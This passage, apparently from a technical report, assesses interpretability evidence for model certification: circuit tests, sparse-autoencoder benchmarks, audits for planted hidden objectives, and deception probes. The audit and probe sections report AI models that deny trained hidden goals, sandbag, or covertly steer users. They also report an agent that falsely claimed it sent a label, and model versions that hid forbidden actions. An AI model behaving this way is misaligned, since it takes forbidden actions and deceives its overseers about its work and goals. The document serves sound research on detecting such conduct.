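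Patching components one at a time can also miss important ones. In GPT-2 small, certain attention heads (units that move information between words) supply the right name, and backup heads take over if an analyst disables them. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, found that the main heads scored only 0.14 for necessity on their own, while the backups scored 0.74. When they also held varying sets of later components at their original values to stop them compensating, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. They compare the main and backup heads to two people throwing rocks at a bottle, where the first rock breaks it but the second would have broken it otherwise. A developer who disables a component and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the model doesn't use it.

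### Five dimensions of evidence

A circuit can do well on one test and badly on another, so Barez and colleagues propose judging every claim about a model's internals on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the method's importance scores match the components' real effects? | Correlation between importance scores and patching effects |
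| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Loss recovery, or the share of inputs on which patching has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement between random seeds, settings or paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Does the behaviour depend on these components, and do other behaviours depend on them too? | Necessity, sufficiency and specificity |
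| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | User studies |

Attribution faithfulness matters because analysts of large models usually estimate the effects of patching instead of measuring them. Exact patching is slow, since it needs a separate run for each component on each input. Edge attribution patching (EAP), a common shortcut, scores every connection in the network from two forward runs and one backward run. It assumes that effects are linear and ignores interactions between components, so someone has to check a sample of its scores against exact patching.

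Causal validity has three measures:

necessity = 1 − (score with the circuit removed ÷ score of the full model)

sufficiency = score with only the circuit active ÷ score of the full model

specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| ÷ sum of |effects| on the target and control behaviours

"Removed" means that the analyst has overwritten the circuit's activations, and "only the circuit active" means that the analyst has overwritten everything else.

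Loss recovery, one of the measures of completeness, is for methods such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that rebuild a model's activations from features. The analyst puts the rebuilt activations into the model and checks how much worse it gets at its task. With *L* for the model's loss, or average error,

loss recovery = (*L*_rebuilt − *L*_ablated) ÷ (*L*_original − *L*_ablated)

The ablated loss is the model's loss when its activations are replaced with something uninformative, such as zeros or averages. Suppose the original loss is 2.0 and the SAE's rebuilt activations raise it to 2.5. If zeros raise it to 7.0, loss recovery is (7.0 − 2.5) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.90. If averages raise it to 4.0, loss recovery for the same SAE is (4.0 − 2.5) ÷ (4.0 − 2.0) = 0.75. A reported recovery of 90% is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer names the replacement.

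For stability, the analyst repeats the analysis *K* times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices a program makes. If *F*ᵢ is the set of features or components found in run *i*,

cross-seed agreement = [1 ÷ *K*(*K* − 1)] × Σ Align(*F*ᵢ, *F*ⱼ), summed over all *i* ≠ *j*

This is the average similarity between pairs of runs. For SAE features, Align can pair off the features of two runs to maximize their total similarity, then report how similar the paired features are.

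### A worked example

Suppose a developer claims that a circuit of 40 attention heads makes its language model refuse requests for malware. The score is the model's average probability of refusal, and the replacement activations come from similar but harmless coding requests. The controls are two other behaviours: refusing to reveal personal data and answering ordinary coding questions. All figures are illustrative.

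| Measurement | Result | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | Score of 0.80 | | |
| Circuit removed | Score of 0.20 | 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.80 | Necessity 0.75 |
| Only the circuit active | Score of 0.56 | 0.56 ÷ 0.80 | Sufficiency 0.70 |
| Random set of 40 heads removed | Score of 0.76 | 1 − 0.76 ÷ 0.80 | Necessity 0.05 |
| Effects on the target and the two controls | 0.60, 0.15 and 0.05 | 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.15 + 0.05) | Specificity 0.75 |
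| Circuit removed, other replacement activations | Score of 0.44 | 1 − 0.44 ÷ 0.80 | Necessity 0.45 |

The comparison with random heads is the most reassuring result, because removing these 40 heads does fifteen times as much damage as removing 40 random ones. The sufficiency of 0.70 means that the circuit reproduces most of the refusals and something outside it contributes the rest. This is fairly typical. Barez and colleagues note that a circuit usually explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

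The specificity of 0.75 depends on which controls the developer chose. Without the personal data control, where the effect was 0.15, specificity would have been 0.60 ÷ 0.65 = 0.92. An assessor should therefore choose the controls and include behaviours likely to share components with the target.

The most serious problem is in the last row, where necessity falls from 0.75 to 0.45 if the developer uses average activations instead of those from harmless requests. With a pass mark of 0.6, the claim passes with activations from harmless requests and fails with averages, although the model and the circuit are the same. Both choices are defensible. Activations from harmless requests isolate what is specific to malware, while averages remove whatever the heads normally carry.

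Scores for real circuits also depend on how they are measured. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for circuit analysis, draws on Miller and colleagues (2024) to warn that changing only the method of overwriting can reverse the ranking of circuit discovery methods. Each research group's code uses its own method, so published numbers are not comparable. Lan and colleagues add that switching from raw scores to probabilities can change which components look most important. Averages can also hide failures. According to *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), earlier researchers searched for and found inputs on which published circuits behave differently from the full model.

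The developer should therefore fix the replacement activations, the score and the pass mark before running the test. A stricter rule would be better for certification. The developer would try every replacement that a competent analyst might defend and report the lowest result, and the malware circuit would then fail.

### The protocol and its limits

Barez and colleagues turn their five dimensions into a procedure:

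1. Define the model, the layers and the behaviour, and say what would count as success.
2. Choose baselines to beat, such as random directions, single neurons or a probe trained on labelled examples.
3. Apply the method several times with different seeds and settings.
4. Measure all five dimensions.
5. Report all five, along with failures, unexplained behaviour and the comparison with the baselines.

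The second step is easy to skip, but if a few single neurons do as well as an elaborate circuit, the circuit adds no evidence to the file. The fifth step is there because researchers often publish only the examples on which their method worked.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas could also be reasonable, that measuring everything may take too many resources in large studies, and that user studies are slow and subjective. A method may also pass on one kind of task and fail on another, for example by explaining a model's factual recall well but its reasoning badly. The most important limitation for certification is that the thresholds may have no theoretical basis and need calibrating. There is no mathematical reason to prefer a pass mark of 0.6 to 0.5 or 0.8. A regulator could calibrate the pass mark by running the test on models whose circuits are already known and finding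 the mark that best separates right answers from wrong ones. Until somebody does this, the pass mark is a convention, and the raw scores deserve more attention than the pass or fail result.

### How well methods find circuits

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, lets researchers compare methods under the same conditions. Mueller and colleagues fixed the models, tasks and altered inputs, and kept some test questions private. The tasks are sentence completion, as in the example about Mary and John, simple arithmetic, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. The models are GPT-2 small and small versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama, the largest of which has 8 billion parameters.

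For a circuit *C* in a full model *N*, MIB defines faithfulness as

*f* = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] ÷ [*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)]

where *m* is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component overwritten. This resembles sufficiency but subtracts what is left when nothing of the original computation remains. The subtraction can matter a great deal. Suppose that overwriting every component of the developer's model still leaves a refusal score of 0.20. An empty circuit would then have a sufficiency of 0.25 under Barez and colleagues' formula. MIB's formula gives an empty circuit 0, and lowers the malware circuit from 0.70 to (0.56 − 0.20) ÷ (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.60. A similar correction raises its necessity from 0.75 to 1.00.

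MIB computes faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and summarises the resulting curve with two metrics. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. A circuit that does the task better than the full model can get a CPR above 1, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues criticise CPR for rewarding this overshoot. CMD is better for certification because the developer claims to explain the model as it is, including its mistakes.

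The best methods easily beat chance. On the sentences about names, EAP-IG-inputs, a refinement of EAP and the strongest all-round method, had a CMD of 0.03 for GPT-2 and 0.01 for Llama, while random circuits scored about 0.75. Its circuits matched Llama less closely on the harder set of science questions, the one task that resembles ordinary use, with a CMD of 0.22.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a model with a known circuit and checked how well each method picked out the right connections. The best method scored 0.81, where guessing would score 0.5. Exact patching of each connection scored only 0.28, although it had the best CMD of any method for GPT-2 on the names task. The low score may be because the team ran this slow method on fewer examples, or because it tests connections one at a time. Whatever the cause, a good score on one model is weak evidence that the same method will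 find the right circuit in another.

Researchers have improved on these results since, but no method is best in every case. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which three teams entered eight circuit methods. One team combined several existing methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 for GPT-2 on the names task, so its circuits recovered more than twice the full model's preference for the right name. Another team generally had the best CMD scores, but its CMD for Llama on multiple-choice questions was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 from plain EAP.

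In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reported the best CMD on three of five Llama tasks and the second best on the other two, compared with MIB's original results. In October, Vaidyanathan and colleagues introduced a method that learns which components matter together instead of scoring them separately. In a single run on MIB's public test questions, it beat the circuits released with *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method published the month before, on CMD and on measures of necessity and specificity. This is progress, but a developer who cites it has to show that the method also works on a model far larger than any in MIB.

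### How well methods find concepts

MIB's second track tests whether a method can find a particular concept inside a model. For example, an analyst who thinks a model adds numbers the way children do at school would look for a "carry the one" variable. In 17 + 25 the carry is 1, and in 30 + 47 it is 0. The analyst takes the activations that supposedly hold the carry in the second sum and copies them into the first. If they do hold the carry, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. MIB counts how often the output changes as predicted.

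The most successful baseline was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns where to look by training on examples of the hypothesised algorithm. For the answer to a multiple-choice question in Llama, DAS swaps worked 94% of the time on average across layers, compared with 86% for selected raw dimensions of the activations and 80% for selected SAE features. SAE features were generally no better than raw dimensions, even though SAEs are meant to separate concepts. For the carry, even DAS reached only 65% at the best layer of Llama, and every method did no better than chance on Gemma. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may contain no carry variable.

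SAEs have a benchmark of their own. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures:

| What SAEBench checks | Measures |
|---|---|
| Features match known concepts | Sparse probing (predicting a concept from a few features) and feature absorption (gaps in a feature's coverage) |
| Features are understandable | Automated interpretability, in which a language model describes a feature and predicts when it will be active |
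| The model still works with rebuilt activations | Loss recovered |
| Features keep concepts apart | Unlearning, spurious correlation removal (SCR), targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and RAVEL |

RAVEL tests whether an analyst can make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan without also changing the language it associates with Paris. In feature absorption, a feature for "starts with S" may be active for 95% of such words but inactive for an arbitrary 5%, because other features are active for those words instead. A feature for deception could have similar gaps, which matters to anyone searching for a hidden objective.

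Designers of SAEs usually try to reconstruct activations accurately from as few active features as possible. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs that do this well do not reliably perform well in other uses. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, were slightly worse at reconstructing activations but did best on five of the eight measures at typical settings. Karvonen and colleagues do not combine the measures into one score because the weights would be arbitrary, and anyone who wants to give an SAE a single grade would face the same problem.

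Some of the measures have since proved unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of SAEBench's tests and advises against using SCR and TPP. At their largest setting, both scores fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. On artificial data with known features, SCR ranked a perfect set of features below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. The most reliable test was a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, but it still did not reliably distinguish similar SAEs. When Chanin trained four similar designs with three seeds each, nine of the benchmark scores gave a different winner for every seed. Chanin also cites a study in which random features matched trained SAEs on several common tests, so a developer who reports a high score should also report the score for random features.

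### Features that change with the seed

The random seed affects which features an SAE learns, as well as their scores. Paulo and Belrose, whose work Chanin cites, trained the same kind of SAE on the same data with different seeds and found that the runs shared only about 30% of their features. Each run may describe the activations well, but which features it finds depends partly on chance.

How much this matters depends on the claim. If the developer finds a feature that is active when the model writes insecure code, and changing that feature changes the code, the finding holds even if another SAE splits the concept differently. If the developer finds no feature for deception, the result is much weaker, because a second SAE might contain one. Training several SAEs and searching all of them would help, and the developer should report how many of them contain a known concept, such as sarcasm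 or flattery. If a known concept appears in only three of ten SAEs, searching a single SAE could easily miss a concept that the model has.

### A guarantee for circuits

Analysts find a circuit using a dataset of examples of a concept, and a slightly different dataset can produce a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) introduces a method that runs any discovery algorithm on many random subsets of the data and leaves out neurons whose membership in the circuit is unstable. The method proves mathematically that adding, removing or replacing a limited number of examples would not change whether each remaining neuron belongs to the circuit. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and on images unlike those in the dataset, the certified circuits were up to 91% more accurate than the baselines and used 45% fewer neurons.

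The word "certified" could easily mislead a buyer, because the guarantee covers only small edits to the dataset. If the bank found a circuit using 1,000 applications, all from salaried people, a certificate covering ten edits would not apply to a dataset of self-employed applicants. The guarantee also doesn't cover a different discovery algorithm or different replacement activations, so the developer's malware circuit could be certified and still fail the necessity test. Nor does it establish that the circuit is the right explanation, because an algorithm can make the same mistake on every subset. The guarantee is still useful because it completely removes one source of doubt, which none of the other tests does.

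### Several circuits for one behaviour

Better measurements cannot remove every doubt. Méloux and colleagues (2025), cited by Lan and colleagues, argue that explanations of a network's internals may be non-identifiable, meaning that several circuits or algorithms fit the same behaviour equally well. Suppose the bank's network works out whether an applicant can afford the loan in two separate places, and either one is enough for the decision. Two analysts could each find one of them and report a sufficiency of 1.0. Both scores would be correct, but either analyst would be wrong to call their circuit the only mechanism. Mahale's experiment with GPT-2 small, in which defensible choices led to contradictory statements, suggests that this problem also arises in practice.

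One reply is that stricter tests can often rule out some of the rival explanations. In the bank's network, each circuit would have a necessity near 0 because the other would take over, which would show that neither circuit alone fully explains the network's behavior. Another test, causal scrubbing, swaps activations between inputs that an explanation treats as equivalent. If an analyst claims that a component encodes only whether the applicant has missed a payment, swapping its activations between two applicants who have both missed payments should not change the network's output. An explanation that leaves out something important will fail this test. Méloux and colleagues themselves propose, in a separate paper, treating interpretability as statistics, with stated uncertainty and tests against explicit alternatives.

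Several explanations may still fit after more tests, but certification does not always require narrowing them to one. If every circuit that passes the tests relies on inferred gender, the bank has a problem whichever circuit is correct. If only some do, the bank can't claim that its network ignores gender. An analyst should therefore search for rival circuits and claim only what all the passing circuits have in common. This works less well for the developer who wants to rule out a hidden objective, because nobody can list every explanation that would fit the model's good behaviour.

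### Tests that are too easy to pass

The other objection concerns causal abstraction, the idea behind MIB's second track. An explanation counts as a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the explanation has the same effect as changing the matching activations. To find the match, the analyst first translates the activations into a new set of coordinates. Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that if the translation is allowed to be complicated enough, almost any explanation will fit, including explanations that include features the model doesn't have.

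Suppose, for example, that the bank's network bases its decisions on the ratio of debt to income, which it computes in a late layer. An early layer only stores debt and income separately. A flexible translation could compute the ratio from those two numbers, let the analyst swap in a different ratio, and convert the result back into debt and income. The network's output would then change exactly as predicted, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the early layer represents the ratio, when the translation had computed it.

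The obvious remedy is to allow only simple translations. DAS uses a rotation of the activations, which cannot compute a ratio. It failed to find a carry in Gemma, so claims can fail this version of the test. Restricting the translation also need not reduce accuracy much. Arad and colleagues report that one team in the 2025 competition tried a flexible translation and a more restricted one, and that the two performed about equally well. They still want further checks that the flexible one finds variables the model really uses.

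A strict test, which allows only simple translations, can miss a concept that the model stores in a more complex form. Allowing more flexible translations makes it possible to find a concept that isn't there. If the bank claims that its network computes a sensible ratio, it should therefore have to pass the strict test. The developer who claims that a hidden objective is absent should have to use flexible translations too, because a search limited to simple ones is more likely to find nothing. The developer should also have to run the same search on a network with random weights to see how often it raises a false alarm.

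## Testing whether the evidence finds real faults and helps its users

Usefulness needs its own tests, because a circuit can pass every test of necessity and sufficiency without helping anyone discover what is wrong with a model. The bank's attribution scores could also be faithful while the loan officers who read them make the same mistakes as before. Explanation utility is how much people's decisions or predictions improve when they get an explanation in addition to what they already had. Debugging utility is how much an explanation improves their chances of finding or fixing a fault. Measuring either requires a comparison group that works without the explanation. A test of debugging utility also needs a known fault, which researchers usually plant.

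### An audit with a known answer

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with a planted fault much like the one the developer has to rule out. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever reward models (the automatic graders used in training) would score highly, even when this did not help the user, and to refuse to admit it. The model also exploited grader flaws that it had never been rewarded for exploiting in training, which suggests that it had learned a general goal and not just a list of habits. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model.

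| Teams | Access to the weights | Access to the training data | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Yes | Yes | All three |
| One | No, queries only | No | No |

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the successful teams used SAEs, among other techniques, to inspect which features were active. Seth and Sankarapu treat the result as evidence for interpretability. But the team that failed lacked both the weights and the training data, so nobody can tell which of the two it needed. Auditors who can search the training data may find an objective by reading about it there. A cleaner experiment would give many more than four teams the same data and assign the interpretability tools at random. The audit does show that people with broad access can find an objective that a model denies having.

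In a second game, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors could not tell from outputs alone which models were deliberately underperforming. Games with human auditors are hard to repeat, because once auditors know the fault, they can't be tested on finding it. Later researchers therefore replaced human auditors with AI agents.

### Repeating the audit on many models

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours across 56 models, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and the researchers added one tool at a time.

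| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with many prompts written by a second model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's side of the conversation, with the same help | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's answer, with the same help | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Shifting the activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

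White-box tools, which read or change a model's internals, did help on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confession. On these models, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. The gains on models that conceal their objectives badly therefore give little reassurance to a developer worried about a well-concealed one.

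Sheshadri and colleagues also examined why useful information did not always lead to a correct guess. On a model biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with SAE features and 1 of 16 without them, although two black-box tools reached 15. On a model that cheated on programming problems, the SAE showed features for competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions. The honesty tool was harmful because it often made models claim faults they did not have, which sent the agent after false leads.

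A white-box tool can also look more useful than it is if black-box questioning would have found the same answer. For example, an auditor doesn't need an SAE to find a rule that the model would reveal when asked properly. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named facts, much as a loan model does. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some described a false rule. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

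When the explanations were truthful, simply asking the model worked as well as any white-box tool or better. When they were false or missing, attribution methods based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each input, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any tool can add to the best achievable accuracy:

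gain ≤ √(½ *I*)

*I* is the information the tool's output provides about the model's next decision, beyond what the auditor already knows from the earlier decisions, the model's explanation and the new case. If *I* is 0.02 nats (a unit of information), the gain cannot exceed √(0.02/2), or ten percentage points. If *I* is zero, the tool provides no gain.

### Planted faults and natural ones

Planting a fault can damage the model in other ways. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, tested 80 of the Pando models and found that their general chat scores had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. Some had learned to answer only "yes" or "no" and gave no reason when asked for one. Wang and colleagues then retrained the models with a different method. The logit lens, a white-box tool that translates intermediate activations into words, improved most on the models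 whose general abilities had recovered most. Some of the tools' poor results may therefore come from damaged test models. *The Model Organism Lottery* adds that the training method affects how visible a fault is, but not consistently across faults, tools or model designs.

Wang and colleagues also built test models for medicine. One favours a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman, and another favours lower doses for Asian patients. Before relying on an audit that found no faults in a vendor's product, a hospital could ask the vendor to show that the same audit method finds faults like these. The test models should be trained using several methods, so that the vendor cannot pick the one that suits its tools.

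Natural faults avoid the problem of artificial training, but nobody knows their causes in advance. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes by editing prompts and observing what changed. For example, Google's Gemma model misread what a short piece of code does in 26 of 30 attempts. After an agent renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30, so the names had evidently misled it.

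The team then asked another AI agent to predict the effects of such edits, with or without tools that read the model's activations. SAEs did not improve predictions over reading the conversation, and neither did two newer tools that describe activations in ordinary language. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies. Tool outputs often mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. One newer tool's output contained an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. These results are evidence against accepting a list of active features as an explanation of why a model did something. The experiment excluded activation patching and other interventions, so those may still be useful.

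### Probes and the arithmetic of rare events

Probes have a narrower job than auditors because they only have to recognise a kind of behaviour that researchers can label. The result that Seth and Sankarapu cite, a catch rate of 95–99% with 1% false alarms, comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). They trained probes on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions and tested them on more realistic deception. The probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999, which is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one.

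These figures leave out how rare deception is. Suppose a developer monitors a million responses, of which 100 are deceptive, and the probe catches 95. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest responses, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of 10,094 alarms are real, or 0.9%. In general,

share of alarms that are real = *pt* ÷ [*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

where *p* is the share of responses that are deceptive, *t* is the share of those that the probe catches, and *f* is the false-alarm rate.

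| Deceptive responses per million | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |

If each alarm takes five minutes to review, staff would spend about 840 hours finding the 95 deceptive responses in the first row. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. Alternatively, a second, equally good monitor could check the flagged responses. If its errors were independent of the probe's, it would leave about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones. But both monitors might well make the same mistakes, such as flagging a story about a liar that a user asked for.

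The rate of deception varies by model. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that misreport their work. One agent could not forward a return label, so it wrote its own file under the original filename and told the user it had sent the label. Of the nine models studied, Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived most often, while an automated judge found no deception in the Claude Opus 5 runs it could reach a verdict on. A developer should therefore estimate the rate for its own model and report it in the evidence file, along with the catch rate at the chosen threshold and the expected number of false alarms per day. These figures are needed because an AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds and shows none of them.

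The original catch rates also depended on how the researchers set the threshold. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute. The released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the method scores whole responses. After Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the catch rate on one dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

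The researchers then tested the probe on models trained to hold a hidden belief and deny it, such as a model that assumes its user is a woman but claims not to know. The probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, was 0.85 when a prompt had requested the lies but only 0.52 on these models, where guessing would score 0.5. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

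### What a deception probe detects

A probe can fail on deceptive cases because of how its developers trained it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a game in which a model tells an ally a secret and gives a rival the opposite answer. In conversations with allies, the true answer and the expected answer are always the same, so a truth probe trained only on those conversations may learn either. In conversations with rivals, the two answers are opposites, and in one model the probe's AUROC was 0.006, meaning it ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

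The second probe also had more training examples, and the prompt stated the secret, so the experiment is very different from an audit of a real model. But it shows that perfect results on honest conversations are no evidence that a probe works on dishonest ones. Other researchers report related problems. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on neutral text failed after small changes of style, though adding four writing styles to the training data helped. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that probes trained with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' default prompts performed poorly across varied kinds of deception.

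Better training data may solve much of this. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes on about 163,000 conversations, labelled by whether the model stated something it had reason to believe was false. Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on agents secretly pursuing a second task, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. The difference was larger at a 1% false-alarm rate, where one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of an agent's harmful steps than a text monitor did.

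The probes also did well on five of the eight hidden-goal models that had defeated earlier probes, separating false denials of a hidden goal from honest denials with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997. This is the best evidence so far that probes could help the developer look for a hidden objective. However, a much simpler measure, the probability the model gave to admitting a lie when asked, had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the probes. In this test, reading the activations added little to asking the model and looking at its output probabilities.

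One of the eight models steered customers towards a fictional cloud provider, but only when its instructions marked them as business customers. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials in that case, at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 2% when the instructions marked the customer as a free user. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when dealing with free users. An auditor who tested only the free-user case would have found nothing, so every clean result should come with a list of the roles and settings tested.

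### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

SAEs take much more compute to train than probes, so a developer who uses one should be able to say what it adds. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two on 113 classification tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines. They asked whether a hypothetical analyst, who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data, would get better results with SAE-based probes among the options. With plenty of data, the analyst picked an SAE probe for 14 of the tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

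Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAE probes to do better in harder conditions, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less prone to error than one that uses thousands of raw numbers. They found no average improvement with small samples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. When the test data differed from the training data, for instance in language, the SAE probes often did worse than plain logistic regression.

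A bank that wants to know whether its network encodes gender has labelled examples, so it should start with a plain probe. A developer searching for an unknown objective has no labelled examples, but can use an SAE to suggest hypotheses, as the AuditBench agent did with AI regulation. The developer can then test each hypothesis by other means.

### Whether explanations help people

In one of the larger controlled studies, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Some saw a model's predictions, and some also saw heatmaps explaining them. In some cases the model was deliberately biased, for example to over-diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

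| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 |

The explanation utility of the heatmaps was therefore about 1.5 points when the model was sound. When the model was biased, the heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost, which could be due to chance. A heatmap may not be enough to qualify a vendor for the US exemption for software that lets clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations.

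Explanations can also make people trust a system too much. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI system's help. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make their final answers more accurate.

Average accuracy can conceal this effect. Suppose a bank's officers review 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The figures are illustrative:

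| | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80 |
| With explanations | 76 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 84 |

The officers make four more correct decisions with explanations, but they also let through 12 of the model's mistakes instead of 8. If the bank had bought the explanations to support human oversight, they would not have served that purpose, even though accuracy rose. The bank should report separately how often officers accept correct recommendations and how often they accept wrong ones, and include enough wrong recommendations in the test to measure the second rate.

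Even people with technical training can misuse interpretability tools. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use two common tools on a dataset with planted problems, and then surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. How useful a method is for debugging therefore depends partly on the user, so a bank should test its own validation staff before it cites results from experts elsewhere.

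### Internal evidence in release decisions

AI developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities, risks and test results. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes evidence from inside the model. Earlier versions had sometimes taken forbidden actions and apparently tried to hide them. Features that the researchers associated with concealment were active during these episodes, which suggested the model was aware of the deception even where its written reasoning left this unclear. This evidence helped the researchers interpret the incidents, but Anthropic restricted access to the model because of its cybersecurity abilities.

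Probes have a more direct effect once a model is in use. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes how Anthropic combines linear probes with other classifiers to block attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. A developer can measure such a system on labelled attacks, adjust its threshold and retrain it when it fails. None of this is possible for a one-off judgement that a model has no hidden objective.

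Cooney and colleagues similarly distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weaker is that a detector adds something useful to a wider audit, and the stronger is that it can support a claim such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has this goal". They consider the weaker hope plausible and the stronger one far beyond current methods. Hollinsworth and colleagues' later results come closer to supporting such a claim but still fall short, since their probe had an AUROC of only 0.63 on one of the eight models. People deciding whether to release a model can reasonably treat an alarm from a probe as a reason to investigate, but they should give much less weight to the absence of an alarm.

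## Assembling the evidence file and assigning a level

The bank now has attribution scores, reset tests and a comparison with a points table. The developer has probe results and records of searches for planted objectives. These results alone don't show which of them support which claim, or how much each has been checked. A readiness level can summarise the checking, as long as someone else can use the file behind it to dispute the level.

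### An illustrative ladder

The five levels below are illustrative. They draw on published proposals, especially Lan and colleagues' guidelines for auditing research on model internals, but no regulator or standards body has adopted them. Each level applies to one claim in one context of use.

| Level | What it means | Items added to the file | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Defined | The claim, context of use and method are in writing | Claim sheet, method description, model hash, pass mark | A second person can say which result would disprove the claim |
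| 2. Repeatable | The producer gets the same result again, and it beats trivial alternatives | Data and prompt sets, code, software versions, random seeds, raw scores | Rerun from the file, null model, simple baselines |
| 3. Tested | The claim survives attempts to break it on held-out data | Held-out set, intervention settings, failure log | Causal tests, changes of seed and setting, results by subgroup |
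| 4. Reproduced | An independent party reaches the same result | That party's own scores, a list of differences, a signed report | Reproduction from the file |
| 5. Maintained | The result still holds in use | Monitoring records, change log, new test results | Scheduled checks, and a re-test after every change |

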